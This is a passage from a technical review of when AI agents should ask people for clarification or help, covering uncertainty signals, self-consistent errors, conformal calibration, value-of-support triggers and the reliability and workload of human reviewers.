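These gains are large, but the scores are still low. Because half the requests were incomplete, an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The new method only just beat this in ALFWorld and was well below it in WebShop. F1 leaves out correct decisions not to ask, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. In ALFWorld, the agents correctly decided whether to ask in 62% to 76% of tasks, compared with 50% for always asking. In WebShop, only two of the five models were above 50%. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests there, and nearly three quarters of its questions were about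 complete ones.

The cutoff of 0.5 also doesn't suit every model. Raising it to 0.75 in ALFWorld improved DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07, because GPT-5.1 then almost never asked. As with other signals, the developer has to choose the cutoff from labelled cases.

Matsnev argues that reporting two numbers instead of a single score distracts the model from its task, citing a fall in average task success from 28.6% to 27.0%. With roughly 2,500 runs per method, a difference this small could be chance. GPT-5.1's success rate on a set of simulated websites fell further, from 32% to 19%.

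Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful mainly because it helps the agent decide whom to ask. If the request is incomplete, the agent should ask the user, ideally before its first action. If the request is clear but the agent doubts its next action, the user may not know which database record to change. The agent could then look the answer up or pass the decision to someone who knows the system. Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction between clarifying, where the agent gets information and keeps control, and deferring, where someone else decides.

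A program could estimate uncertainty about the request by sampling several interpretations of it and measuring how much they differ, as INTENT-SIM does for single questions. This takes more computation than asking the model to report its own uncertainty, but it happens only once, at the start of a task, before the agent has changed anything.

### Comparing the signals

No signal in these studies both takes little compute and is reliable enough to use without testing it on the agent first. If an agent can rehearse a task safely and usually succeeds, comparing the outcomes of several runs is a reasonable first choice. Otherwise, a developer could check the request for missing details at the start, then use labelled runs to test whether token probabilities or stated confidence are better signals than the step number. The table lists what each signal requires and the main evidence for it.

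| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | When it is available | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of actions | Token probabilities | None | Before each action | Mean best AUROC 0.63; often points the wrong way (Bouchard and Chauhan) |
| Stated confidence at each step | Text only | One line per step | Before each action | Forecast of success: AUROC 0.53 and 0.29 in ALFWorld, worse than the step number; better than it for Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA (Lin and colleagues) |
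| Self-assessment of the transcript | Text, or token probabilities for the "True" version | One model call | Tested only after the last action | Mean best AUROC 0.69; 0.23 to 0.66 for the "True" version on airline tasks (Bouchard and Chauhan) |
| Agreement on the next action | Text only | Five samples per step | Before each action | AUROC at most 0.59, from one model and 50 tasks (Bouchard and Chauhan) |
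| Agreement on actions across full runs | Safe copy of the environment | Three extra runs | Before acting, if the agent rehearses; tested only afterwards | Mean best AUROC 0.71 (Bouchard and Chauhan) |
| Agreement on outcome across full runs | Safe copy and a judge model | Three extra runs and three judge calls | Before acting, if the agent rehearses; tested only afterwards | Mean AUROC 0.69; 0.34 in one case where most runs failed (Bouchard and Chauhan) |
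| Stated uncertainty about the request | Text only | A few lines per step | Before the first action | Mean F1 0.46 and 0.68, against 0.67 for always asking (Matsnev) |
| Step number | None | None | At every step, but informative only late in long runs | AUROC 0.76 and 0.77 in ALFWorld, 0.50 and 0.56 on HotpotQA (Lin and colleagues) |

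## Errors on which every sample agrees

Comparing several runs can reveal a mistake only if some of the runs avoid it. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to send a contract before a supplier's office closes. The office closes at 16:00, but most web pages in the model's training data gave an older closing time of 17:00. The assistant samples ten answers, and all ten say 17:00, so they form a single group and the entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would also give an entropy of 0, so no entropy cutoff can separate the two cases. The assistant sends the contract too late without asking the user about the closing time.

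### How often it happens, and what detectors miss

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such a mistake a self-consistent error. For each question, they generated one answer at temperature zero and 15 more at 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested how well several signals separated right answers from these errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of trivia and science questions.

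| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy drops from one of the best signals to the worst. This follows almost by definition, because a self-consistent error has the least possible disagreement, so a correct answer can tie with it but can hardly look more certain. The 0.46 therefore matters only to the extent that such errors are common.

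Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five instruction-tuned models 22,267 trivia questions. Depending on the model, 2.5% to 9.3% of the answers were wrong even though their tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. When the researchers drew ten more samples for each of these errors, the models repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. Confident, repeated errors therefore affected about 4% of all questions. Errors with lower token probabilities can also repeat, so the total share of questions with repeated errors is probably higher.

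Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.51 for the instruction-trained models. This seems inconsistent with the table if the figure covers all the models' errors. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each type, so an overall AUROC of 0.51 would require almost nine in ten errors to be self-consistent. In their data, only 5% to 16% of the errors passed the 0.95 mark. The 0.51 may mainly describe those confident errors.

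### Errors despite available knowledge

The assistant in the example has learned the wrong closing time. A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They asked them again after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the questions the model now got wrong.

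The cutoff for each measure of certainty, including semantic entropy, was the one that best separated right answers from these errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still classed as confident, depending on the model and the measure. A rule that abstained when samples differed missed more of the errors than rules based on token probabilities. These percentages cover only errors that the changed prompts brought out, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

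### Samples that share an earlier mistake

Samples can also agree because they all build on the same earlier mistake. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. Unsupported claims tended to come in runs. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and later claims outnumbered first claims by almost four to one (10,900 to 2,858).

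Chakrabarti's explanation is that a false claim becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next words. The model's uncertainty about its next token (its entropy) peaks at the first false claim and halves within one token, because a fluent continuation is easy to predict. But the comparison covers only false claims. If entropy fell equally on later true claims, it would distinguish true claims from false ones as well as before.

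The same thing could happen to an agent that resamples only its next action. If it copied the wrong booking number at step 3, all five proposals at step 4 would use that number. Rerunning the whole task would give it another chance to copy the number correctly.

### Larger models

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the total as the models grew. Suppose a small model makes 20 varied errors and 5 self-consistent ones per 100 questions, while a large model makes 5 of each. A disagreement trigger that caught every varied error would catch 80% of the small model's errors but only 50% of the large model's. It would miss five errors per 100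 questions with either model, and the large model would still make fewer errors overall.

Simhi and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was about as certain of its errors as a 9-billion one, or slightly more so. Chakrabarti makes the stronger claim that bigger models are less reliable, but this refers to how fast their error rates rise during an answer, relative to where they start. In one test, the error rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose by 153%, but only from 11% of its claims to about 28%. The smallest model's error rate rose by 14%, from 63% to about 72%.

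### Training that narrows the answers

The evidence that training matters is stronger, although the size of the effect varies greatly. Huang and colleagues compared each instruction-trained model with its base model, which has learned only to predict text. The base models made confident errors on 0.2% to 0.5% of questions, at most a tenth of the rate for the instruction-trained models. An agent that acted alone whenever the average token probability was at least 0.95 would be right in 96% to 97% of those cases with a base model, but in only 74% to 89% with an instruction-trained one.

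Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often ten sampled answers to a question all fell into one group. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruction-trained version. Three other instruction-trained models had lower rates, at 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3. These figures include questions where the samples agreed on a correct answer, and they depend on the grouping method. On a larger set of questions, 40% had a single group when answers were compared by wording and 79% when they were compared by numerical representations of meaning.

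Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off, drawing eight samples per problem across two model sizes and five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

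But reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models mostly got wrong, from 37% to 14%. Agreement remained a good signal, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on those maths problems and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other benchmarks, only slightly below the values without reasoning. Perhaps agreement works better in maths because a calculation can go wrong in many places and give many different numbers, while a half-remembered fact may have one obvious wrong answer.

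### Does a statistical signal avoid the incentive to sound sure?

Graders that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage a model to answer anyway. A sampling trigger avoids part of this problem because it never asks the model to report its confidence. For base models, there is also reason to expect the share of samples that agree on an answer to match the chance that the answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that when 70% of the samples gave the same answer, for example, that answer was right about 70% of the time.

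Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models learn. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model gave its main answer a probability of 70% in cases where it was right only 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers would reduce the penalty. They argue that training will probably make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict early on which answer it will give. They have proved parts of this argument and tested its predictions. Calibration was unreliable in instruction-trained models and in base models that reasoned before answering.

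Later training pursues other goals. In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that this greatly over-represents the majority view. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model originally gives each the same probability. In the standard formula, the trained model's best odds for A are

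(0.6/0.4)^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so A gets 98% of the samples. This is the same as taking the raters' 60–40 split and lowering the temperature to 0.1.

Training that rewards only verifiably correct answers can also narrow the range of answers a model samples. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), the entropy of 256 sampled answers fell after such training at every level of difficulty, even on questions the base model almost never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes that the model learns to give less varied answers to questions it can solve, and then does the same on questions it can't. *BODHI* (2026) also reports less varied reasoning after this kind of training in four model families.

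Rewarding preferred or correct answers in training can therefore have the side effect of making disagreement between samples a weaker signal. These results can all be explained without assuming that the model hides its uncertainty. None of the studies tested whether graders that penalize "I don't know" make the effect worse.

### What calibration can do about it

Conformal calibration accounts for self-consistent errors when it bounds the failure rate, as long as new requests resemble the calibration cases. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled requests with ten samples each. All ten samples agree on 600 requests, and 30 of those 600 answers are wrong. Under the conformal abstention rule, the strictest threshold that still lets the agent answer gives an upper bound of (30 + 1)/1,001, or 3.1%, on the share of all requests answered wrongly. The agent can therefore answer alone when all ten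 samples agree if the user accepts wrong answers on 5% of requests, but it must ask every time if the user accepts only 2%.

Calibration doesn't show which 30 answers are wrong in either case, because all 600 have the same score. Liu points out that conformal calibration can't separate answers that the underlying signal doesn't distinguish. A better trigger needs information that the samples don't contain. If the agent asked about all 600 answers, the person would answer 20 questions for every error caught.

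### Looking beyond the samples

The easiest change is to reword the request between samples. Simhi and colleagues tested two introductions to the prompt and used semantic entropy to measure certainty. Of the errors that looked certain under at least one introduction, only 7% to 27% looked certain under both, so rewording would have made many of them easier to notice. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than its base model, so rewording may help most where ordinary samples are too uniform. It won't help if the model has learned only the supplier's old closing time.

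Token probabilities can differ even when every answer has the same meaning, so they could in principle catch a repeated error, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes. In practice they help only a little. On questions where all the answers fell into one group, Liu found an AUROC of 0.60 for token entropy, close to the 0.56 that Tan and colleagues found for token probability.

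Probes of the model's hidden states do better if they are trained on answers marked right or wrong, because a probe trained to predict semantic entropy would miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Running a probe takes very little compute, but training a correctness probe requires labelled answers.

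A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. In Tan and colleagues' method, the second model reads the first model's answer once, and a probe estimates from the second model's hidden states whether the answer is right. The second model doesn't have to answer the question itself, whereas they estimate that comparing samples from both models would take 10 to 20 extra generations per question.

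The second model can also work alone, which is useful if the agent's own model is available only through a provider's interface. A probe of Llama 3.1 70B detected Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.87. A probe of Qwen itself reached 0.83, and a probe of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.81. These tests used factual questions, but if a user's request is ambiguous, two models trained on similar text may well misread it in the same way.

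Another option is to train several small add-ons to one model and measure their disagreement. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that this method detected a Gemma model's errors on open-ended questions better than semantic entropy did, but that the results were less consistent for other models.

The program could correct the closing time by checking the supplier's current website. Chakrabarti's study used web search this way, but only to label claims for the experiment, so it doesn't measure how many errors such a check would catch in an agent. Each check also adds a search and another model call, and it can't determine which bowl a user meant.

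Developers who train their own models can try to keep the range of answers from narrowing. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that ties agreement between samples to correctness. Huang and colleagues changed preference training so that the model gains nothing from widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers beyond a limit. Compared with ordinary preference training, this cut confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the data but by only 2% after one. It made no real difference for Qwen3-8B, whose released version had shown the largest relative rise in confident errors. Excessive preference training is therefore probably not the whole cause.

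A random audit, in which the agent asks about a random selection of the requests on which its samples agree, needs no second model. Auditing 60 of the 600 requests in the example would catch about 3 of the 30 errors. The same 60 questions would catch more if the agent asked about the answers that scored as most doubtful on another signal. If the AUROCs in the first table carried over, and the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the questions would catch about 4 errors if chosen by token probability, about 10 if chosen by a probe of the agent's own model, and about 14 if chosen by the probe with a second model. Only the random audit would give an unbiased estimate of how often the agent is wrong when all its samples agree.

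## What asking costs and whether the answer helps

Sending an agent's most doubtful answers to a person improves the result only if that person is more likely to be right than the agent. If an office agent can't tell whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, the user probably can't either. The signals described so far mostly estimate how likely the agent is to be wrong, but whether to ask also depends on how likely the person is to correct the mistake.

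### The value of support

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, base a trigger on this second probability. The agent first produces an output alone. It can then ask a person, a tool or another source of information for support and produce a second output. Support is beneficial if the second output is materially better. For questions with a checkable answer, this means the first output was wrong and the second is right. The value of support is the probability that support will be beneficial, given the request and the first output.

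The missed-support error is the rate at which the agent acts alone when help would have been beneficial. If help would have corrected 20 errors and the agent acted alone in 6 of those cases, the missed-support error is 30%. An agent that always asks has a missed-support error of zero, so Kiyani and colleagues look for the rule that asks least often while keeping this error below a limit.

Suppose the office assistant handles 100 requests of three kinds:

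| Kind of request | Requests | Wrong when acting alone | Errors the user could correct | Value of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting dates | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Parcel arrivals | 40 | 24 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Expense categories | 40 | 6 | 6 | 0.15 |

The user could correct 20 errors, and the limit on missed support is 30%, so the agent has to catch 14 of them. The agent is wrong 60% of the time on both meeting dates and parcel arrivals, so a trigger based on the chance of error treats them the same. With that trigger, the agent has to ask about all 60 of those requests to catch the 14 errors. With a trigger based on the value of support, it asks about the 20 meeting dates and a random third of the expense categories, and catches 14 errors on average with about 33 questions.

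Kiyani and colleagues prove that a threshold on the value of support is always the best rule. Every question counts equally toward the limit and, on average, reduces the number of missed cases by its value of support, so the agent should ask the questions with the highest values first and stop when it reaches the limit. If a question's value is exactly at the threshold, the agent may have to choose at random whether to ask it, as with the expense categories.

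This treats every question as equally burdensome, which Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If a wrong meeting date wastes 30 minutes of the user's time and a question takes one minute to answer, asking is worthwhile whenever the value of support is above 1/30, or about 3%. If the question goes to a lawyer who needs an hour to answer it, asking is never worthwhile for the same mistake.

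### Learning from random questions

An agent doesn't know in advance how valuable help will be, so it has to estimate this from experience. But it finds out whether help was beneficial only when it asks. If it underestimated the value of help with expense categories and stopped asking about them, it would never collect the evidence to correct its estimate.

The online algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose, called SOS, therefore asks some questions at random. Each request gets a score that estimates the value of support. If the score reaches the current threshold, the agent asks. If not, it still asks with a small probability *μ*. After each answer, the program adjusts the threshold. With ε as the limit on missed support and *η* as a step size, the rules are:

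- If the score had reached the threshold and help was beneficial, the threshold rises by *η*ε.
- If the score was below the threshold and help was beneficial, the threshold falls by *η*(1 − *μ* − ε)/*μ*.
- If help was not beneficial, the threshold stays the same.

With *η* = 0.05, *μ* = 0.1 and ε = 20%, the threshold rises by 0.01 in the first case and falls by 0.35 in the second. The fall is much larger partly because the agent asks about only one in ten of the requests below the threshold, so each beneficial case it finds there represents ten.

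These steps balance when about 22% of the beneficial cases lie below the threshold. The agent asks for help in a tenth of those cases, chosen at random, and misses the rest, which are 20% of all beneficial cases, as intended.

The score can improve at the same time. One version of it is a logistic regression on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text of the request. After each answer, the program adjusts the regression to better predict whether help will be beneficial. A poor score leads to more questions, but the limit on missed support doesn't depend on the score's quality. Similarly, a poor model makes conformal prediction sets larger without reducing their coverage.

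The limit also holds without exchangeability, but the proven bound is loose. With the settings above and 95% confidence, the missed-support error could exceed the limit by up to 69 percentage points after 1,000 beneficial cases and 6 points after 100,000. In the experiments, the error settled near the limit much sooner, so the bound is probably very pessimistic. Still, an office assistant might never handle enough requests for the bound to give a useful guarantee.

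Random questions also set a minimum help rate. With *μ* = 0.1, the agent asks about at least a tenth of requests on average, even if only 4% would benefit from help. Lowering *μ* means fewer questions but makes the threshold adapt more erratically.

### Tests on four tasks

Kiyani and colleagues tested SOS with simulated help on four tasks: medical diagnosis, questions about a table, household plans and competition mathematics. For diagnosis, the program revealed further findings from the dataset. For the table questions, the model could run database queries, and for the household plans it received the locations of objects. For mathematics, the model DeepSeek acted as a tutor, answering specific questions without giving away the solution.

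They compared SOS with letting the model decide for itself whether to ask. The table shows how well three models made that decision in five of the twelve model-task combinations. The last column is the share of beneficial cases that a model would miss if it asked equally often but at random.

| Model and task | Right alone | Right with help | Help beneficial | Model asked | Missed support | Missed at random |
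|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, diagnosis | 37.4% | 36.9% | 10.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, diagnosis | 49.8% | 76.5% | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, diagnosis | 44.1% | 54.7% | 20.3% | 54.0% | 27.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 57.4% | 66.6% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, maths | 90.8% | 92.2% | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |

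In two of these rows, and for Qwen on household plans, the model chose when to ask no better than chance. Gemini asked for help on 65% of the maths problems, although help would have corrected its answer in only 4%. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it described asking as worthwhile "if there is any doubt".

For each combination, Kiyani and colleagues set the limit for SOS to the missed-support error of the model's own decisions and compared how often each method asked. SOS asked less often than the model in all twelve combinations when it used scores learned from embeddings, and in eleven when it used scores that combined the embedding with the model's own estimate.

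When its own estimate alone determined whether to ask, the model sometimes asked less often than when it decided directly, and sometimes much more often. In the maths prompt, the estimate was the model's stated probability that an expert's reply would lead it to a different, correct answer. This was therefore an estimate of the value of help, but Gemini gave about the same number whether or not help would have been beneficial, on both maths and table questions.

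These comparisons show that an agent can learn to ask people for help less often, but the error rates are often too high for real use. Matching Qwen's own decisions in maths means missing 71% of the cases where help would be useful. The main comparison shows the best of several learned scores for each combination, so a developer who had to pick one in advance might see a smaller improvement.

For Gemini on diagnosis tasks, a score computed from the request alone worked about as well as one that also included the model's answer. If this holds for other tasks, the agent can decide whether to ask before generating an answer. It may not hold for problems whose difficulty only becomes clear once the model starts solving them.

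The missed-support error doesn't count diagnoses that help changes from right to wrong. In the first row of the table, help would have corrected 10.6% of Qwen's diagnoses, but Qwen's overall accuracy fell slightly with help, so about 11% of its diagnoses must have changed from right to wrong. By this measure, Qwen should still ask as often as its limit requires, even though always asking would make it no more accurate than never asking.

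A deployed agent also rarely learns the correct answer, so it usually can't tell whether help was beneficial. Kiyani and colleagues suggest counting help as beneficial whenever it changes the output, if the help is reliable. If the person is often wrong, this rule would also count changes from a right answer to a wrong one as beneficial, and teach the agent to ask that person more.

### When the person answers wrongly

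KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the user always picks the right option when the prediction set contains it. Suppose a user wants 85% of tasks to succeed, and the prediction sets contain the right option in 85 of 100 tasks. The robot acts alone in 40 tasks and is right in 36. It asks in the other 60, and in 49 of those the set contains the right option. If the user picks it every time, 36 + 49 = 85 tasks succeed.

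If the user picks the right option only 90% of the time, the questions lead to about 44 successes instead of 49. Total successes fall from 85 to 80 out of 100 tasks, even though the prediction sets still have the guaranteed coverage.

A stricter threshold can compensate for the user's wrong answers, up to a point. Suppose at a target failure rate of 8%, the robot acts alone in 30 of 100 tasks and is right in 29. It asks about the other 70, and the right option is on the list in 63 of them. If the user picks that option 90% of the time, about 29 + 57 = 86 tasks succeed. The user gets the success rate they wanted but has to answer 10 more questions per 100 tasks than with the looser threshold.

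Making the threshold stricter eventually stops helping, because a robot that always asks is only as reliable as the person answering, as with R2-VLA's expert. Asking can even reduce accuracy. In the example, the robot was right in 29 of the 30 tasks it handled alone, and the user would have got only 27 of them right.

Wrong answers compound over a task, just as wrong steps do. If each of three answers has an independent 90% chance of being correct, all three are correct only 73% of the time.

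How often people err depends on what the agent asks. Users know which bowl they meant but may not know whether it can go in the microwave. Even when they know the answer, they may misread the question or tap the wrong option. A developer can account for such mistakes in calibration by having real users answer and counting failed tasks, as R2-VLA does with its simulated expert. The users should answer the questions the agent would ask in use, because their accuracy on easy questions may be a poor predictor of their accuracy on hard ones.

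### What people do with a short list

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people choose better when they see a prediction set. They randomly assigned 450 paid participants to one of three tasks: identifying an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. Within each task, a third saw no suggestions, a third saw the model's top three options, and a third saw a conformal prediction set. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage, which the participants were told.

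People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three options in all three tasks, scoring 59.1% against 55.4% on the emotion task. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options, and their length also indicated how certain the model was. In a follow-up with the same emotion model, a less efficient conformal procedure raised the average set size from 2.5 to 2.8 options, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster, perhaps because reading a list also takes time.

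The results are less encouraging for an agent than these averages suggest. The sets helped most when they contained a single option, which is when a conformal trigger would not ask. People without suggestions were also less accurate when the model produced larger sets, so an agent that asks only when its set holds several options tends to ask the questions that people most often get wrong.

On emotions and names, the model alone was also more accurate than the people it assisted. Its first choice was right on 67.2% of the emotion comments, eight points higher than the accuracy of people who were given conformal sets. Passing every comment to these participants would therefore have lowered accuracy. Passing on only the comments with several options in their sets might still have helped, since the model is less accurate on those too, but these figures don't settle that.

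A list of suggestions can also mislead people. People who saw the model's suggestions tended to do worse than people who saw none on kinds of object that the model recognised poorly. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define counterfactual harm as cases where a person who would have been right alone gets it wrong because of the system. This is unavoidable when that person must choose from a list that lacks the right answer. Their method limits how often this harm occurs, but they found a trade-off between reducing it and raising average accuracy.

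Adding an "Other" option did not solve this problem in an experiment where 2,751 people classified distorted photographs into 16 categories (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*). One version of the system made people choose from the prediction set, while the other also offered "Other", which let them pick any category. People were more accurate without "Other" at every competitive setting of the failure rate.

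This makes sense if people often reject a list that contains the right answer. Suppose the list contains it for 95 of 100 photographs. An "Other" option can then help with at most 5 photographs, so it lowers accuracy if it leads people to reject the list on 6 that they would otherwise have answered correctly. In this study the classifier was right 84.8% of the time and people without help 76.0%, so a person who disagreed with the list was often mistaken.

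The result probably does not carry over to questions about what a user wants. If someone meant a glass dish and the robot offers only the plastic and the metal bowl, removing "an option not listed here" would force them to approve an action they don't want. A closed list is easier to justify for questions of fact, where the model may know more than the person.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to decide from a prediction set is not well defined. A set of two options doesn't show which is more likely, and its coverage is only an average over many cases. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's ranking and probabilities, so their trial doesn't show whether people would choose better with that information.

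### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that can reach several people could send each question to the one most likely to answer it correctly. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, choose the expert based on the options in the prediction set. If the set contains one option, the system accepts it. If it contains several, the system sends the case to the expert who has distinguished between those options most accurately in the past.

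Suppose the prediction set for a photograph of a skin lesion contains melanoma and an ordinary mole. One doctor is right on 85% of all lesions but only 70% of cases where the choice is between these two diagnoses. Another is right on 75% of all lesions but 90% of cases with that choice. The system sends the photograph to the second doctor. It would choose the first doctor if the set contained almost every diagnosis.

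Earlier methods train a model to decide when to defer and to whom, and need retraining when the team changes. With the conformal method, a developer can add a doctor by supplying a record of the doctor's past answers. In tests on skin lesions, the conformal method used 840 labels per expert, compared with 8,000 for the trained methods. It was more accurate than all of them with two of the three image classifiers. On everyday photographs, its accuracy was similar to theirs.

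The skin-lesion test used synthetic experts with accuracies from 14% to 80%. Such large differences make it easy to benefit from choosing the right expert, and a real team of dermatologists would probably differ less in accuracy.

The score for each expert can also overstate their accuracy, because it uses only past cases in which both the right answer and the expert's answer were in the set. Suppose the set contains melanoma and mole, and a doctor who saw 20 such cases identified 9 correctly, confused the two once, and gave some other diagnosis 10 times. The score is 9 out of 10, although the doctor was right in only 9 of 20 cases. This would matter less if the doctor had to choose from the set.

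Bary and colleagues also chose the target failure rate that gave the highest accuracy on labelled cases. This is a reasonable way to get the best performance from a team, but it means the user no longer decides how many failures to accept.

A system can also ask several people and combine their answers. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses the prediction set to choose which experts to consult, and assumes that their predictions are independent. If three people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. The gain is smaller if they all find the same cases hard. Either way, the workload triples. Asking several people makes sense for a medical diagnosis, but not for finding out which bowl a user meant, since only the user knows that.

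### The reviewing workload

Agents that seem equally good can differ greatly in how many questions an organisation has to answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the data company Scale AI, proposes a way to measure this before deployment. The organisation first states how reliable the agent and its reviewers must be together. The method then uses one set of cases to find the policy that reaches this target with the least review, and tests that policy unchanged on new cases.

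Researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the agent searches an intensive-care patient's record and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent returns a verdict with a stated confidence, and the system either accepts the verdict or sends it to a clinician.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share of cases reviewed at a 76% target |
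|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

These systems would look the same on a leaderboard, but with 1,000 audits a month, clinicians would review 392 with GPT-5.4 and 296 with Sonnet 5. If a review takes ten minutes, the difference is 16 hours of work a month. A plausible reason for the difference is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

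Both review rates are surprisingly high for a gain of about three percentage points. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its accuracy to about 83%. The extra reviews could come from a safety margin added so that the policy passes the test on fresh cases, from mistakes by the reviewers, or from stated confidence that is no better than chance at finding errors. Stated confidence also tends to take only a few values, so a small change in the cutoff can send many more cases to review.

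The method does not require stated confidence. A developer could use token probabilities or agreement between several runs instead and compare the review rates at the same target. That comparison would be a more practical test of a signal than AUROC. If people review the work only at the end of a task, the developer can calculate the effect of each cutoff from saved runs. If they intervene during the task, the agent has to run again under each policy, as in the calibration of R2-VLA.

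Bary and colleagues note that tired or overworked experts make mistakes, so a reviewer who is right 95% of the time on ten cases a day may do worse on a hundred. Accuracy measured in a short calibration session could therefore overstate the reviewer's accuracy over months of use.

### Listed options, open questions and halts

Once an agent has decided to ask, it can list the options, ask an open question or stop and hand over the task. The trials with prediction sets come closest to comparing the first two. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people given a conformal set did better than people who chose from all 10 or 20 categories without suggestions. But the group without suggestions still saw every category on the screen, whereas a user who answers an open question has to think of the answer unaided.

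Users can answer a list of options quickly, and the robot can already carry out each one. A list works best with two or three options, and for questions about the user's wishes it should include a way to reject them all. If the prediction set contains most of the options, a list mainly shows the user how little the agent has narrowed down the request, and an open question such as "What would you like me to do with the bowl?" is simpler.

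An open question also lets the person think before they see the model's suggestions. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) start from the person's list of possible answers and let the model revise it. The model may only rarely remove the right answer from the list, and when the right answer is missing, the model must add it at least a chosen share of the time.

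They prove that lists are shortest on average with two probability cutoffs, one for the answers the person suggests and one for all other answers. Suppose an agent asks a technician why a machine has stopped, and the technician suggests the fuse or the cable. The model gives a probability of 0.50 to the fuse, 0.03 to the cable and 0.35 to the pump. With a cutoff of 0.05 for the technician's suggestions and 0.30 for other answers, the final list keeps the fuse, drops the cable and adds the pump.

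The developer calibrates each cutoff with the usual conformal method, using past cases in which the person's list did or did not contain the right answer. This requires recorded lists from real people, who may change how they answer as they get used to the system.

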